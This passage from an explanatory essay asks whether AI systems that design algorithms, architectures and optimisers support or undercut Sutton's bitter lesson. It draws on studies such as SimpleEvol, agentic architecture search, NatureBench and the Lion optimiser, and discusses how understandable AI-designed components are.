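The less handcrafted systems gained more from better models, as the bitter lesson would predict. But this is partly because a system that is better with every model will appear to make better use of stronger ones. Zhu and colleagues define performance as roughly 1/gap, where the gap is how much worse a solution is than a reference solution. Suppose a better model cuts one system's gap from 10 to 8 percent and another's from 5 to 4 percent. Both gaps shrink by a fifth, but the first system's performance rises from 10 to 12.5 and the second's from 20 to 25, so the second has twice the slope.

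The rankings avoid this problem. SimpleEvol was competitive when run with weak models and moved towards first place as the models improved. With GPT-5-mini, the strongest model in the study, it had the smallest gap in all six settings, although its lead ranged from 0.02 to about 0.9 percentage points.

SimpleEvol also has some hand-designed structure. When Zhu and colleagues stopped it from keeping its best heuristic so far, the gap on 50-city tours rose from 10.0 to 14.6 percent. They ran that test with a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, and the change might matter less with a stronger one.

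The reference tours came from LKH-3, a human-written solver. Even with GPT-5-mini, SimpleEvol's heuristics produced 50-city tours about 5 percent longer than the reference and 200-city tours about 9 percent longer. The comparison is unequal, because the heuristics choose one city at a time and never revise earlier choices, while LKH-3 keeps improving a complete tour. But these results compare ways of managing a language model and don't show that machine-written algorithms beat the best human ones.

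### Telling an automated designer about the task

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) combines a language model with a conventional search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposes and tests up to 160 network architectures. It then turns the best one into a template with up to 20 slots and several alternatives for each, and an evolutionary algorithm searches the combinations. The system did better than published results on 11 of 17 tasks. It also outperformed the expert-designed architecture on all ten tasks for which the benchmark supplied one, though sometimes narrowly.

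Part of that lead may come from size and training. For example, the system's network for classifying satellite images had 54.7 million weights, against 0.48 million for the expert's. When Jeong and colleagues set a much lower limit on the number of weights for three tasks, error rose on one and fell on the other two. The smaller networks relied more on processing suited to the task, such as taking the logarithm of brightness in telescope images. So a language model, like a human designer, built in more structure when it had fewer weights.

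The system worked on seven of the tasks without being told what the data represented. Jeong and colleagues reran four of them after describing each task to the language model.

| Task | Error, blind | Error, told the task |
|---|---|---|
| Add three handwritten digits | 2.42% | 0.88% |
| Multiply three handwritten digits and give the last digit | 3.53% | 1.03% |
| Identify an author from three words | 44.17% | 43.93% |
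| Predict the result of a chess game from a position | 31.39% | 35.34% |

On the two arithmetic tasks, knowing what the labels meant removed about two thirds of the errors, and the results beat every published figure Jeong and colleagues list. Exact human knowledge of the task was therefore still very useful to an automated designer that could act on it.

Jeong and colleagues found the chess result surprising. In the logs, the blind system tried several kinds of simple model before proposing an architecture, while the informed one skipped this step and relied on prior knowledge of chess. Sutton made a similar complaint about human researchers. But the information may not have hurt performance. Ten blind runs on the chess task had an average error of 34.59 percent with a standard deviation of 2.82, so the informed run's 35.34 percent was typical of blind runs, and the blind run in the table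 was lucky. The other three tasks had no repeated runs, so their differences are uncertain too.

### The cost of searching over designs

The 17 main runs cost $988 in total, or about $58 each, of which $13 paid for the language model. The networks were small, and each was trained on a single old graphics card. The system tests up to 320 designs at 30 percent of the full training length, then trains 16 finalists in full. This adds up to about 110 full training runs, which nobody could afford for a leading language model.

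Whether a search saves compute overall depends on how often people use the result. Suppose the search uses as much compute as k training runs and finds a design that reduces the compute for each later run by a factor of m. After n later runs, the search has saved more compute than it used if n × (1 − 1/m) is greater than k. If the design halves the compute, a search that used as much as 110 runs breaks even after 220 later runs, while one that used as much as three runs breaks even after six. Searching for a learning rule is more likely to save compute overall than searching for an architecture made for one task, because many people can reuse the same rule.

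Developers of large models can search for designs at a small scale and use the winner at a large one. But the search could favour built-in structure that becomes a handicap at the larger scale, repeating the mistake Sutton attributes to human researchers. In the earlier invented example of crossing error curves, a search at 256 units of compute would always choose the structured system, which loses its lead at about 3,100 units. This doesn't always happen, since Oh and colleagues report that their rule also worked for agents with far more weights and data than those used to discover it.

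### Research led by AI systems

Clune's extrapolation also depends on whether AI agents can improve on published methods. *NatureBench* (2026) describes 90 tasks that a team including researchers at Tsinghua University took from papers in Nature-family journals. The tasks come from the natural sciences, so they are only indirect evidence about AI research. The team also kept only papers whose results a program could score without human judgement, so the tasks suit automated research better than most science does. Each agent received the data and the goal but not the published method, and had no web access. The best of twelve agents, running Claude Opus 4.7, clearly beat the published result on 16 tasks (17.8 percent) and at least roughly matched it on 43. In 45 percent of failures the agent had chosen the wrong method, and in another 24 percent it had too little compute. Newer models may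 do better. In almost half of their valid successes, the agents turned a scientific problem into a familiar one of predicting labels from examples. This fits the bitter lesson well, because the agents often succeeded by applying a general method where scientists had designed a special one.

### Whether the lesson would still apply

In his 2025 interview with Sutton, Patel suggested that AI systems that do research could reverse the bitter lesson. The number of human researchers can't keep up with exponentially growing compute, so methods that depend on their work fall behind. But if AI systems do the research, the number of researchers grows as fast as compute. It might then make sense for millions of them to work on what Patel called "artisanal solutions", the hand-crafting that Sutton advised people to give up.

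Suppose performance is T^a × D^b, where T is the compute spent on training and D is the amount of design work. If people do the design, D stays roughly constant, and nearly all progress eventually comes from increasing T. If AI systems do it, training and design draw on the same compute budget, and the best share to spend on design is b/(a + b), whatever the size of the budget. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, that is a quarter. In this model, design work becomes negligible only if AI systems can't do it.

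The model assumes that more design work always helps. Sutton's third observation is that the gains from built-in knowledge level off. If they do, the best share for design falls as compute grows, even when AI systems do the work. Patel's argument answers Sutton's point about researchers' limited time, but not his point that built-in knowledge can make a program harder to scale.

Sutton himself doubted the premise, saying that AI systems that aren't already superhuman won't supply superhuman knowledge. He noted that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by learning from experience instead of human knowledge, and asked why anyone would bring in expertise from other agents. When pressed, he said that the bitter lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next 70 years. He was more interested in whether an AI with extra compute should use it to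 become more capable or to send out copies of itself to learn different things.

The architecture experiments give Patel's suggestion some support at a small scale. The automated system designed a separate network for each of 17 small tasks for $58 apiece, which an expert would hardly have done. Cheap design makes specialised components more worthwhile, but the reinforcement learning rule points towards general ones. So even if AI systems take over the design of AI, we can't tell from Sutton's history whether they will mostly produce general methods or many specialised parts.

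### Whether people could understand the designs

Clune thought an AI-generating algorithm would probably produce "a complex machine whose inner workings we do not understand". He hoped people could still learn from it by taking it apart and by comparing the minds that different runs produced. Sutton expects more understanding. In the same interview, he said that people can have children without knowing how intelligence works, but he thinks they will understand the intelligence of designed AI systems. Existing designs range between these expectations.

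The DeepMind rule is the hardest to understand because it has no readable equations, only the weights of a network, and nobody can write down why it makes a particular update. Oh and colleagues studied it from the outside and found that some of its internal predictions anticipate large rewards and how uncertain the agent's later choices will be. They have published the weights of the 103-environment rule so that other people can test it.

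Google's Lion optimiser, from 2023, is almost the opposite. An optimiser is the part of a training program that turns gradients into changes in the weights, and researchers found Lion with an evolutionary search over short programs. The whole rule takes three lines:

u = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)

m ← 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

w ← w − η × (u + λ × w)

Here w is a weight, g is its gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, η is the step size and λ controls how strongly weights shrink towards zero. Since u is only a sign, gradients determine which way a weight moves but not how far. Lion also needs less memory than Adam, the most common hand-designed optimiser, because it keeps one running average for each weight instead of two.

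People can work out some of Lion's behaviour by hand. If a weight's magnitude is above 1/λ, then λ × w is larger in magnitude than u, so the weight shrinks whatever the data. With λ = 0.5, training pulls any weight outside −2 to 2 back into that range. Later in 2023, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin proved that Lion minimises the training error subject to this limit, which the search had not been told to impose. So people came to understand an automatically discovered design within months.

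The search found a longer program with redundant steps, which the Google team simplified by hand to those three lines after checking that performance didn't suffer. Lion reduced the compute needed to train some image models by up to five times, but it was often only about as good as Adam on language, and its advantage shrank with small batches of training data. The search took about 3,000 days of computing on a single TPU chip, which is a lot of compute for three lines of code but very little per user once many people use them.

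Programs written by language models are somewhere in between. Each SimpleEvol heuristic comes with a plain-language description, but the same model writes the description and the code, so someone still has to check that they match. Jeong and colleagues could explain much of what their search changed, such as adding gates, which let a network scale signals up or down, to the chess networks that lacked them. They could not explain in as much detail what the trained networks had learned.

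| Design | Form | What people can explain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's learning rule | Weights of a neural network | What some of its predictions track |
| Lion | Three lines of mathematics | The whole update and the limit on the weights |
| SimpleEvol's heuristics | Code with a description | Every step, if someone reads the code |
| Searched architectures | Code for a network | Every operation, but not what training puts into it |

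AI systems designed by AI therefore don't have to be harder to understand than those designed by people. That depends largely on what kinds of answers the designers of the search allow. A search over short programs returns something people can read, unlike a search over network weights. People could still fail to understand readable code, because AI systems doing research can write it much faster than people can read it. Kenny, whose language model won at NetHack, never read the program it wrote to play the game.

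Even a fully understood update rule such as Lion leaves the trained network as opaque as before. To produce networks people can understand, a search would have to select for them, for instance by looking for ways to train weight-sparse transformers with less compute. It would need a reliable score for understandability, because a poor one would favor designs that only look understandable.

Oh and colleagues used a network as their rule because it can be much more flexible than simple equations. We don't know how much of their improvement came from that flexibility, because nobody has run the matching search for readable rules. That experiment would search over short programs with the same environments and compute, then compare the best program with the network on tasks not used in either search. The difference would directly measure how much performance is lost by requiring an AI-designed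 component to be understandable. A large laboratory could easily afford the experiment at the cost of the original search.
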